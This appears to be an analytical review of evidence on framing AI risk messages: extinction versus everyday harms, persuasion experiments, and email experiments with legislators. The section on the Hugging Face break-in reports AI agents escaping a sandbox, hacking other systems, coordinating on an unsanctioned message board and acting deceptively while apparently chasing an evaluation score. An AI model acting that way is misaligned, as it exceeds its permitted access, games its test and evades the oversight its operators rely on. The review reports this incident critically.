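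The audience was unusual even before the talk. 93% already agreed with a statement on making extinction risk a global priority, while the same statement got 70% agreement in a 2023 US poll and about 40% among Harvard undergraduates in 2024. This self-selection did not create the rise between the two surveys, because the same people answered both, but it makes the size of the rise hard to apply to anyone else. People who spend an evening at such a talk may be unusually willing to believe the speaker, though people who already put the risk at 50% have less room to move up than people who put it at 5%.

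Another 40 people answered only the first survey. Some may have left early because they were unconvinced. If none of the 40 changed their minds, the average rise across all 129 people who took the first survey would be 6.4 × 89/129, or about 4.4 points.

There was also no control group. Random changes would not explain why 29 people's answers went up and only 6 people's went down, but a wish to agree with the speaker or an hour spent thinking about catastrophe might. The organisers could have surveyed a similar audience before and after a talk on another subject, to see how much answers change when people fill in the form twice. To measure the effect of Soares's arguments in particular, they would have needed a comparison talk on AI risk that made a different case.

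At a public debate in June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. The audience began 67% to 33% in favour, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. The organiser, Munk Debates (2023), reported that only 3% had changed their opinions by the end, and the movement was away from the motion. A yes-or-no vote misses smaller changes, so more people may have shifted than the figure suggests. Soares faced a questioner rather than an opponent, which may be one reason he did better.

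### A short text or a conversation

The two surveys had different audiences, questions and answer formats, so comparing the 1.3 points in one with the 6.4 in the other does not show that conversation works five times as well as text. Experiments with AI chatbots provide a fairer comparison, because researchers can randomly assign people to read a text or have a conversation on the same issue.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared how well written messages and conversations persuaded British adults on a wide range of political issues. Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message written by an AI model, while others discussed the issue with the model for about nine minutes on average. The conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with one model and 52% more with another. Those figures imply that the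 message moved opinion by about 7 points on a 100-point scale and the conversation by about 10. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to the first model remained.

In contrast, Argyle et al. (2025) found that interacting with an AI was not much more persuasive than a single generic message, though all four kinds of AI persuasion they tested changed attitudes.

Where conversation has an advantage, it may be because it contains more facts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, although the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations about conspiracy theories, tested this by changing the chatbot's instructions. When the chatbot had to be brief, conversations shrank from 1,226 words to 588, with no detectable loss of persuasive effect. When it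 had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument, the effect was much weaker. These results are more encouraging for people who write short briefings than for people who write slogans, because even the shorter conversations were more than twenty times the length of a one-liner.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the largest shift in opinion. The researchers gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use in everyday life. At the end of the study, some participants had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, while a control group talked to a chatbot about autumn. The persuasive conversation moved opinion by 21 percentage points.

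That figure is a change in the share of people in favour, so it does not mean that the average person moved a fifth of the way along a scale. Velez and colleagues treated one survey item, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as a ballot, counting anyone in favour as a yes and everyone else, including neutral people, as a no. A person who went from neutral to mild support therefore counted as a new yes vote. On the study's three-question, five-point scale, the same conversation moved people by about half a point. The researchers had chosen basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it, and they measured the effect immediately after the conversation.

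For eight weeks before this, another group had used a chatbot that slipped in arguments against their view whenever the subject came up naturally. It moved the ballot measure by 1 point, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Velez and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing between receiving a message and accepting it. Four in ten people in this group never received one, but this was only part of the problem. After adjusting for lack of exposure, the researchers still estimated an effect less than a fifth as large as that of the open conversation, and people whose everyday chats offered more openings were no more persuaded. When basic income came up, the sentences that named it totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

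Like those passing mentions, a slogan in a speech is brief, and the listener is usually thinking about something else. The comparison is imperfect because campaigners want people to notice a slogan, whereas the chatbot's mentions were meant to avoid detection. But both have to reach people who have not been paid to pay attention. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues more broadly that the strong effects in AI persuasion studies have not shown up in the outside world.

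### From the public to policymakers

The same measurement problems would almost certainly affect surveys of officials. Few officials are likely to have a settled probability of extinction in mind, so their answers could also depend on whether they respond with a slider or a row of buttons. An official may also call an argument compelling out of politeness, or because it is well put, without changing their mind.

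The sizes of the effects are much less likely to carry over. Guntermann and Lenz re-examined paired experiments on elites and citizens, and looked separately at the 28 treatments that had clearly affected citizens. Elites responded significantly differently in 12 of these (43%), compared with 12% of the full set. Guntermann and Lenz thought 28 cases too few for strong conclusions, and selecting treatments with large measured effects on citizens tends to exaggerate the gap. Even so, a message that works on the public could easily work better or worse on officials.

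The figures for conversation also come mostly from chatbots, and campaigners who meet a legislator in person will probably not match them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was reliably more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, apparently because it could supply more information more quickly. After coaching, the human experts matched the AI, but only when it was limited to human speed and message length.

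The Harvard newcomers' 12-point shift is the most hopeful result for campaigners. García Martínez thought most of the British parliamentarians ControlAI briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI, so they may have had as much to learn as the newcomers did. But there were only 15 newcomers, all of whom had chosen to come, and none had to explain a change of mind to a party leader.

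## Extinction, everyday harms and real incidents as frames

The arguments in the AI Impacts survey and at Kestin and Soares' Harvard event all led to the conclusion that AI could end humanity or leave it powerless. Campaigners could instead begin with lost jobs, harm to children or something an AI system has already done. Three tests from 2024 to 2026 bear on which framing works best with the public. In the first, people who read about extinction came to think AI was more capable of causing it. In the second, messages about extinction ranked last among six themes. In the third, talk of catastrophe did not convince conservatives until they heard about a real break-in by AI agents.

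### The distraction objection

Some critics want campaigners to stop talking about extinction, whether or not it persuades people. They argue that it distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this line in a reply to the editorial.

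*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) splits the objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms into steps and questions each one. One step is that such talk feeds hype and investment in AI. But ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the alarm, in which case less alarm would not have meant less investment. Even if the alarm did bring in money, it would not necessarily draw attention away from present harms. Companies also have reason to care about these harms, since a biased or abusive product can damage their brand.

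Researchers can directly test one version of the objection, that people have a limited capacity for worry. If that is right, reading about extinction should make people less worried about bias, misinformation and job losses.

### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, looked for this effect in three online survey experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the texts from real news items in the style of The New York Times, so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone.

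The 10,800 participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Three thousand Americans took part in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They rated statements about what AI might do. "Capability" meant how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it, "likelihood" meant the chance of an outcome within ten years, and "impact" meant how significant the outcome would be.

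The table shows how much the extinction headlines moved the average rating. A dagger marks results that were still statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran.

| What participants rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28† | – | +0.25† |
| AI's capability of causing existential catastrophe | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
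| AI's capability of causing immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18† | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The extinction headlines had a modest effect on what people thought AI could do, raising the average by 0.25 on a five-point scale. The rise would be the same if one reader in four went up by one point and the rest did not change. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms are also positive, although only one is clearly different from zero.

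A critic could reasonably point to the seventh, the fall of 0.42 points in May. It would be highly significant if it were the only result, but Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of those would probably have passed the usual 5% threshold by chance. After correction for the number of tests, the fall just missed significance.

The effect also did not reappear in June. The June estimate has a standard error of about 0.15, judging by its p-value of 0.45, so plausible effects range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. The May experiment differed in that half of its participants were British and each participant rated one statement of each kind, whereas the June participants rated all of them. Five headlines might still distract people very slightly, but a large effect looks unlikely.

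Even after reading about extinction, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones and thought AI more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of both kinds of harm about the same, which is odd because human extinction would presumably be worse than harms such as biased hiring. Perhaps people do not really picture extinction when they rate it, or perhaps they give most things that sound serious a high score on a ten-point scale.

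### Public worry and officials' time

A participant could give both extinction and job losses high ratings, because rating one highly didn't require rating the other lower. Many people seem to worry about AI in general. Clearer Thinking, which runs online psychology studies, asked people about 16 separate concerns and found that those who worried about one tended to worry about the others too. One underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers.

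Officials have limited time. If a committee has ten days of hearings left this year and uses six of them on loss of control, it has four for discrimination, fraud and everything else, though its members may be just as worried about discrimination as they were before.

Hoes's own summary, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, is about "alertness to present problems", not what governments do about them. The 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes the same distinction. It counts the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but considers the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention an open question. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make well-documented harms less visible.

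Talk of extinction could also draw attention to present harms, if it persuades a committee to hold twenty days of hearings on AI instead of ten. Events in the autumn of 2023 are consistent with both this view and the view that it draws attention away from them. At the UK's AI Safety Summit, three of the four roundtables about risks dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances or loss of control, and only one with harms to society. But President Biden's executive order on AI, which came out the same week, covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as safety testing. Nobody knows how the summit or the order would have differed if campaigners had never mentioned extinction.

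To test the objection on officials, researchers would have to measure something scarce, such as hearing days or staff hours. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank outcomes, which forces a choice, but a ranking by the public is a poor guide to how a committee would divide its time.

### Eighteen messages and a forced choice

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for messages that would get the public to press for regulation. They work for the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, which both want governments to do more about AI risk, and for Blue State, a campaign agency.

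On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Every respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages at random, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. Market researchers call this maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. In its simplest form, a message's score is:

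score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown

A message that appeared 1,000 times, and that people picked as best 350 times and worst 150 times, would score 0.20.

Each message appeared about 1,063 × 15 × 4 / 18 ≈ 3,500 times, which is enough to tell fairly similar messages apart. MaxDiff requires far fewer people than the 196,000 it would have taken to test the 2022 contest's 80 lines. This is partly because each person compares the messages with one another, so it hardly matters that some start out more worried than others.

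But the scores are only relative. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores average roughly zero however good the messages are. Someone might be willing to sign a petition after reading any of the four messages on the screen, but find the one about extinction slightly weaker than the rest. That message would count as the loser, even though the person would have signed after reading it. The test also had no control group, so it cannot show whether any of the 18 messages made people more willing to act than they already were.

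Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Messages about children also did well and were the most consistent, while those about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Extinction had the lowest average. According to the abstract, it was the weakest theme across all demographics, but in the detailed results it was worst or second-worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

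Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people respond to tangible harms but not to abstract ones. The result for weapons of mass destruction complicates this, because few Americans have experienced those either. People may take a catastrophe seriously if they already know what the weapon does and who might use it.

Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. One mental health message, a very short story about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt "what's even real anymore", did so badly that it lowered the whole theme's average. The other two averaged zero. One or two clumsy messages about extinction could have had a similar effect, though the gap may well be too wide for better wording to close.

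### What "mobilising" meant

The paper describes the respondents' task both as choosing the message that would most spur them to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative, and as choosing the most compelling message. These choices can differ, because people can find a message compelling without its changing anything else, as the music text in the AI Impacts survey showed.

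Nobody in the MaxDiff test had to sign or write anything. The focus groups give some reason to doubt the result for jobs. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but seldom connected their own to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs may therefore hold people's attention without leading them to contact their representative.

Mobilisation tests and belief tests can also rank the same messages differently even when both work perfectly. Take two invented groups of 1,000 people:

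| | Extinction message | Jobs message |
|---|---|---|
| People who believe the danger is real, before | 300 | 750 |
| People who believe the danger is real, after | 400 | 755 |
| People who would sign a petition, before | 20 | 20 |
| People who would sign a petition, after | 25 | 60 |

The extinction message changed twenty times as many minds as the jobs message, but the jobs message gained eight times as many signatures. Most people who saw the jobs message already believed that AI threatened jobs, so it could change few minds. They may have signed because it reminded them that they cared, or persuaded them that a petition could help. Something similar could explain why the Harvard newcomers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe rose by 12 points after an hour's discussion, while extinction came last in a contest for the most motivating message.

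Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological reasons why extinction does not move people to act. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms affect how people respond to messages about AI. The first reason cannot fully explain the pattern, because focus groups repeatedly brought up teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots, and messages about children still did well. The third fits better, since a parent can easily imagine losing a child.

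*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology entrepreneur, describes a randomised trial that the research group Social Change Lab ran with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Participants read about one of several harms, and the researchers measured their willingness to act. On the resulting index, environmental harms scored highest at 100, while jobs scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The extinction score does not mean that 14% of people would act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is a better test than stated willingness, but that figure combines all the groups, so readers cannot tell from it which text produced the most signatures.

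Extinction came last in both countries, but jobs came first only in the American test. One possible reason is that Trippenbach and colleagues' six themes did not include environmental harm, so jobs were never tested against it. The "most mobilising" message in any of these tests is only the most mobilising of those the researchers included.

The same post contrasts the biggest protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, with a petition against one data centre in Pennsylvania. About 300 people marched in London in February 2026, and more than 1,800 signed the petition. The comparison is unfair to PauseAI because marching takes much more time than signing. Ideally, researchers would randomly assign people to read different texts, then offer everyone the same action. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) came closer to this in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient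 Issue*, a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy that tracked signatures on Change.org petitions. But they studied AI's economic effects, so the experiment does not compare extinction with everyday harms.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack, and they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

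The news came out while the research firm Engagious was part-way through testing a script about AI risk. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of dial tests with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The first round was on 28 and 29 July, and the second was on 13 and 20 August.

The first script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build the technology, as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the break-in, in which an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox" (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked others and acted deceptively.

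Most participants had not heard about the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and concludes that the story made catastrophe plausible to both sides. It gave an example to people who had dismissed the risk as conjecture. Several groups compared the incident to films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*.

Unlike the line about cockroaches in the 2022 contest, the break-in is evidence that AI agents do not always stay within their limits. The agents were able to get around restrictions and inclined to do so, and these are two of the conditions for losing control of AI. But they were taking part in a hacking test, they seem to have been pursuing a better score rather than power, and people regained control. An official who hears only that an AI "escaped" may feel misled on learning the rest.

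The break-in may also make people overestimate how often such incidents happen. People judge how common an event is by how easily an example comes to mind, a tendency that Trippenbach and colleagues describe in discussing chatbot suicides and see as an opportunity for campaigners. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) likewise recommends concrete, real-life examples when talking about AI's effects on communities. One vivid case can show that an incident is possible, but officials also need to know how many agents ran without incident.

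### Reading a dial test with a changed script

The improvement between rounds might not be due to the break-in alone, because Engagious changed at least two other things. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users did not think applied to them, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. It also acknowledged in the new script that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which could by itself have made sceptics more receptive.

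The rounds were also two or three weeks apart. Most participants in the second round still did not know about the break-in, but they may have heard other news about AI in that time. Engagious could have separated the effect of the new text from everything else that had changed by having a control group listen to the July script in August.

The groups were probably small too, as focus groups usually are. Engagious' two-page summary omits the number of participants, the dial scores and the sponsor. Suppose that 5 of 10 conservative men had found catastrophe plausible in July and 8 of 10 in August. The standard error of that 30-point rise would be about 20 points, so the 95% confidence interval would run from about −10 to 70 points. People in a focus group also hear one another, so one horrified participant can alarm the rest.

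The August result is still worth following up. If conservatives in several groups went from scoffing at an idea to taking it seriously, something in the new script probably helped, and the break-in is the most obvious candidate. A survey experiment with a few thousand people could cheaply test whether it did.

### Company heads as messengers

The first round is weak evidence that company heads make poor messengers to conservatives. Conservatives might have distrusted Musk, Altman and Amodei, or they might have rejected any prediction that came without an example. The second script both removed the speakers and added an example, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

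Speakers from the AI industry do face some distrust. In the Seismic Foundation's survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, 42% believed that AI developers do not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% believed that they do. But distrust does not necessarily make a warning less persuasive, since a listener who thinks that executives care only about sales might be struck to hear them criticise their own product.

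Researchers could test whether the messenger matters by attributing the same warning at random to a company head, an independent scientist or nobody. Brodeur's 2025 experiment on AI and the environment did something like this with scientists and journalists, and the choice of messenger made very little difference. Negative messages increased support for regulation whoever delivered them. This result may not apply to company heads, who have much more at stake than journalists.

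In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed about 6,200 Americans statements by public figures without naming the speakers. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV's call for AI builders to cultivate moral discernment, while 38% agreed with Altman's statement that AI could make the future vastly better. The survey shows that a message can do well or badly even when the audience doesn't know who is speaking. It doesn't show how well Altman's warnings work, because the statement it tested was optimistic.

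Attitudes toward insiders may also have changed since the dial tests. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher's resignation post drew more than 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026).

### Safeguards without fear

Engagious also asked about six policies. The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks. Companies would have to report worrying incidents and have a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. The government would tighten export controls on AI chips. States could pass their own safety laws if Congress did nothing, and citizens would have more say over data centres.

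Participants in the first round supported all six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. People can want a kill switch without expecting anyone to need it. Several of the policies also appeal to people for reasons unrelated to extinction. For example, conservatives were especially concerned about China getting chips, and residents near a data centre may dislike the noise.

Toscano and Stone found a similar pattern in a much larger sample. They asked when AI companies should face major fines. Seventy per cent supported fines if an AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant, but only 43% did for incorrect study help. Respondents apparently cared how bad the harm was, and did not mind that one of the serious cases was still hypothetical.

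This support may be shallow. Engagious tested an opposing script, but it promised miracles in health, food production and the economy, and Engagious itself describes the arguments as weak. A competent lobbyist would talk about the cost of testing or argue that rules would help China. Some conservative men raised the point about China without prompting, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement to address it. Liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules or that government would enforce them badly. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general.

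### Why the rankings differ

| | Hoes and Gilardi | Trippenbach and colleagues | Engagious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Five news headlines with introductions | Short messages, four at a time | A script in several stages |
| Measure | Ratings of capability, likelihood and impact | Most and least compelling message | Dial movements and discussion |
| Comparison | People who read nothing | The other messages | An earlier round with a different script |
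| What an extinction message must do to succeed | Raise a rating | Beat jobs and children | Sound plausible to the group |

All three tests suggest that people accept everyday harms more readily than extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated everyday harms as more likely, and Trippenbach and colleagues' respondents found two kinds of everyday harm more compelling. Engagious' first script failed to convince conservatives about catastrophe, and the narrative that appealed to both sides began with jobs, data centres and children. However, Engagious had planned that order in advance and does not report testing any other.

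The studies seem to conflict over whether talking about extinction is useful. Much of this apparent conflict comes from the last row of the table. A message can raise someone's estimate of a danger by a quarter of a point and still be the least motivating of four, so Hoes and Gilardi's result is compatible with last place in the MaxDiff test. Participants could also give a higher rating on their capability question because AI now seemed able to cause a catastrophe, without expecting that it would.

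The conflict with Engagious' first round is harder to explain by measurement alone, since both tests measured belief. But Hoes and Gilardi used material that looked like news, while the first Engagious script relied on the authority of three executives. An average can also hide a political split. If the headlines had moved liberals by half a point and conservatives not at all, a sample with equal numbers of each would still show an average rise of 0.25 points.

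None of this establishes which framing works best with legislators. In a separate experiment, researchers emailed competing framings to legislators' offices. Everyday harms look like the better opening for a campaigner who needs public pressure. If the goal is to help a listener understand why loss of control is possible, a documented incident is more promising than a slogan or a famous name.

### From everyday harms to catastrophe

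Trippenbach and colleagues accept that AI could cause extinction, but they want campaigners to mobilise people over everyday harms and then win laws that also reduce that risk. Public anger about chatbots and suicide, for instance, could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. A government could then use the same measures to guard against extinction. Environmental politics offers a loose precedent, since separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually merged into one agenda.

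The paper describes three ways this could fail. Legislators might respond with content warnings or age limits for chatbots, which would calm the public without giving regulators any power over the most advanced systems. Companies could portray the campaign as a moral panic. Campaigners would also eventually have to explain the connection to catastrophe, and would then face the same scepticism as before, perhaps from supporters who felt they had signed up for something else.

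Much depends on which policy people demand. Testing by the Department of Energy could detect both a chatbot that harms children and an agent that evades its controls. A greater say over data centres might satisfy many of the same voters, but it would do little to stop agents like those that broke into Hugging Face.

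## An email experiment with 7,300 US state legislative offices

In late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out, the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed almost every state legislator in the United States about AI. They report in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023) that stories got officials' attention at least as well as expert information did, and that emails presenting AI as a contest between countries did as well as those presenting it as an ethical problem.

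This was a field experiment on policymakers at work, so it avoids the biggest weakness of the surveys of the public. But Schiff and Schiff measured only engagement, meaning whether an office clicked on a link, registered for a webinar or attended it.

### Six emails

The researchers worked with a non-partisan AI think tank and preregistered the study. They randomly assigned more than 7,300 legislative offices to one of six emails, each combining one of three strategies with one of two framings.

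| Strategy | Competition framing | Ethics framing |
|---|---|---|
| Story | Growing competition between the US and China | The wrongful arrest of Robert Williams |
| Expert information | Facts about AI's economic and geopolitical effects, with a fact sheet | Facts about AI's social and ethical effects, with a fact sheet |
| Background (control) | A description of the think tank, with a link to its website | The same, with an ethical emphasis |

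Detroit police arrested Williams in 2020 after facial-recognition software wrongly matched him to footage of a shoplifter. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar on AI policy that Schiff and Schiff hosted in December 2021.

The control group is well chosen because those offices also received an email about AI from a think tank, so the novelty of such an email cannot explain why the other groups responded more. However, the emails linked to different pages, and a legislator might click on a story about a wrongful arrest simply because it looks more interesting than an organisation's website. The webinar was the same for everyone, so registrations are a fairer comparison than clicks, but the headline results combine the two.

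### From percentages to percentage points

Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control emails, and stories raised it by 34%. The practical importance of these increases depends on the share of offices that responded to the control email. Neither the paper's abstract nor Schiff and Schiff's later account for a London School of Economics blog gives that share or a confidence interval for either increase.

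There is a clue in a Danish experiment on politicians. Senninger and Seeberg, in *Which Information Do Politicians Pay Attention To?*, found that 25.3% of their recipients clicked, and described this as "on par" with the American study. Suppose, then, that 25% of the American offices engaged overall and that the three strategies had equal numbers of offices. If c is the share in the control group:

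(c + 1.28c + 1.34c) / 3 = 25%, so c ≈ 20.7%

Expert information would then have raised engagement by about 6 percentage points, and stories would have raised it by about 7. The table shows how much these estimates depend on the overall rate. The ranges extend two standard errors either side of each estimate, assuming about 2,430 offices per strategy.

| Overall engagement (assumed) | Control group | Gain from expert information | Gain from stories |
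|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.5% | 0.7 points (−0.3 to 1.6) | 0.8 points (−0.1 to 1.8) |
| 10% | 8.3% | 2.3 points (0.6 to 4.0) | 2.8 points (1.1 to 4.5) |
| 25% | 20.7% | 5.8 points (3.4 to 8.2) | 7.0 points (4.6 to 9.5) |

Schiff and Schiff's overall click rate was probably a good deal higher than 3%, because they treat both gains as real, and with so few clicks they could not have distinguished either one from chance. A rate that low is possible in this kind of study. In the spring of 2021, Purtle, Nelson and colleagues emailed 6,509 state legislators about child maltreatment, and 3.2% clicked on the link in the first email (*Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, 2022).

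Even at 25%, most offices behaved as they would have anyway. Of every 100 offices that received a story, about 21 would also have engaged with the control email, 7 engaged because of the story, and 72 had no recorded engagement. The gap between stories and expert information would be just over 1 point, with a standard error about as large, so there is no good reason to think that stories did better than expert information.

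### Clicks by staff and by software

Some of the clicks may have been automated. Many organisations run security software that follows links in incoming emails to check for malware, and the sender's records can show this as a click. *Bot clicks in 2026*, an analysis by the newsletter analytics company GlueLetter, classed 56% of more than 105 million clicks on newsletter links as automated. The share for legislatures in 2021 may have been much lower, or higher. Schiff and Schiff mention no correction for automated clicks in the abstract or the blog account.

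Random assignment limits the damage, because the software should be about equally common in every group. Suppose that it clicks on links in 10% of offices, whichever email they get, and that people click in 10% of control offices and 14% of offices that receive a story. The recorded rates would be:

- control: 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 19%
- story: 0.14 + 0.10 × 0.86 = 22.6%

The true increase of 40% would look like 19%, while the gap would shrink only from 4 points to 3.6. Automated clicks are therefore more likely to have hidden part of an effect than to have created one. They could create one if the security software treated the links differently, for example by checking an unfamiliar fact sheet but not the think tank's home page. Webinar attendance would be a useful check because security filters would not add to it.

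Counting opened emails would have been worse. According to *Engagement with health research summaries via digital communication to All of Us*, a study of emails to participants in a US health research programme, Apple changed its system in September 2021 so that it always recorded an email as opened. The study also notes that clicks can miss people who read a short summary and feel no need to click for more. This is a particular problem when testing slogans, because an aide could read the whole slogan in the email and repeat it to the legislator without appearing in the data.

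When a person did click, it was probably often an aide. That is still a partial success, because aides brief legislators and help write bills.

Purtle and colleagues emailed the offices about child maltreatment, varying the subject line and content. In the first round, 22.8% of offices viewed the version that included the economic cost to their state, compared with 18.5% for a version with only national figures on how common maltreatment was. The effect was confined to Democrats, and it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for legislators in the same state behaving alike. Far fewer offices clicked on the policy brief, and the rates hardly differed, at 3.3% and 2.9%. Looking only at views would therefore have made the economic message seem successful. Only 16 legislators, about 1 in 400, asked to consult the researchers.

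(Their paper is also a good example of why percentages need checking. It gives the view rate as 42.6% higher with the economic message than with a third version, though the rates were 22.8% and about 15%, and 22.8 is more than 50% higher than 15. They seem to have divided the gap by the midpoint of the two rates instead of by the lower one.)

Some descriptions of the AI experiment go beyond what it measured. *Setting the Agenda for AI* (Schiff 2022), the dissertation that first reported the experiment, concludes that people promoting a policy can use persuasive stories to "influence legislators". The blog account calls stories "at least as persuasive" as expert information. The published abstract is more careful and mostly refers to engagement.

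### Stories, facts and statistics

People who work on AI policy often assume that officials mainly lack technical knowledge, and governments have set up task forces and fellowships to supply it. Schiff and Schiff were surprised that stories did as well as expert information on such a technical subject. Stories may make the subject easier to understand. Or almost any specific content may work better than a description of a think tank, in which case we would learn little about stories in particular from the experiment. An email with specific but dull content, such as the timetable of a federal AI programme, would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

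The stories also described real events and came from a think tank that described itself and its work. They are closer to the account of the Hugging Face break-in that Engagious tested on focus groups than to the cockroach line from the 2022 contest, so their success is weak evidence that invented analogies work.

Senninger and Seeberg's Danish experiment seems at first to support offering politicians expert information. On 15 October 2021, about a month before local elections, they emailed 6,281 candidates for municipal councils and offered a short report on either climate change or public schools in the candidate's region. The emails were almost identical, except that each promised one of four kinds of information. Senninger and Seeberg expected candidates to be most interested in what rival parties were doing, but statistics and public opinion attracted the most clicks among the 6,035 candidates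 in the main analysis.

| Information offered | All candidates who clicked | Sitting councillors who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 26.9% | 28.9% |
| Public opinion | 26.5% | 26.0% |
| Rival parties' positions | 24.4% | 21.0% |
| Media coverage | 23.2% | 18.9% |

The differences are small. Media coverage did 3.7 points worse than statistics, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 6.7 points. Rival parties did 2.5 points worse than statistics, but the interval includes zero. Sitting councillors preferred statistics much more strongly, perhaps because they had to decide on schools and budgets and not only campaign on them.

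The Danish findings don't contradict the American result, because nobody in Denmark received a story. A report that counts newspaper articles about climate change is very different from an account of one man's arrest. The Danish emails also came from university researchers, and Senninger and Seeberg acknowledge that politicians may especially want statistics from that source. Emails from a newspaper or a campaign group might have produced a different result.

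One clear advantage of the Danish study is that a click is much more likely to show that the politician was interested, because local candidates generally have no staff to handle their email. Roughly 9,500 candidates were competing for about 2,400 seats, so many of these politicians did not hold office. Interviews with 18 of the candidates and councillors help explain the pattern. They described learning about problems from citizens and then using statistics to understand them. They gave less weight to rival parties and the media, which they felt did not reflect real problems. Politicians have good reason to say this whether or not it is true, but it fits what they clicked on.

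Most of the clicks came soon after the emails went out, between 6:55 and 7:20 a.m. Candidates may have been checking their messages then, though security software would produce the same pattern. About 8.5% of candidates went on to ask for a copy of the report, which software is unlikely to do. The rate of these requests did not differ significantly among the four kinds of information.

The subject of the report made as much difference as the kind of information in it. Among candidates, 27.2% clicked on the reports on schools and 23.4% on those on climate change, a gap of 3.8 points. Schiff and Schiff's emails were all about AI, so they cannot show how AI would compete with schools or roads for an office's attention.

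### Competition with China or ethical harm

Schiff and Schiff found that state legislators in both parties engaged as much with the ethics emails as with the competition emails. Campaigners in Washington often present AI policy as a race with China because they think politicians care more about national strength than about ethics, but the state legislators showed no such preference.

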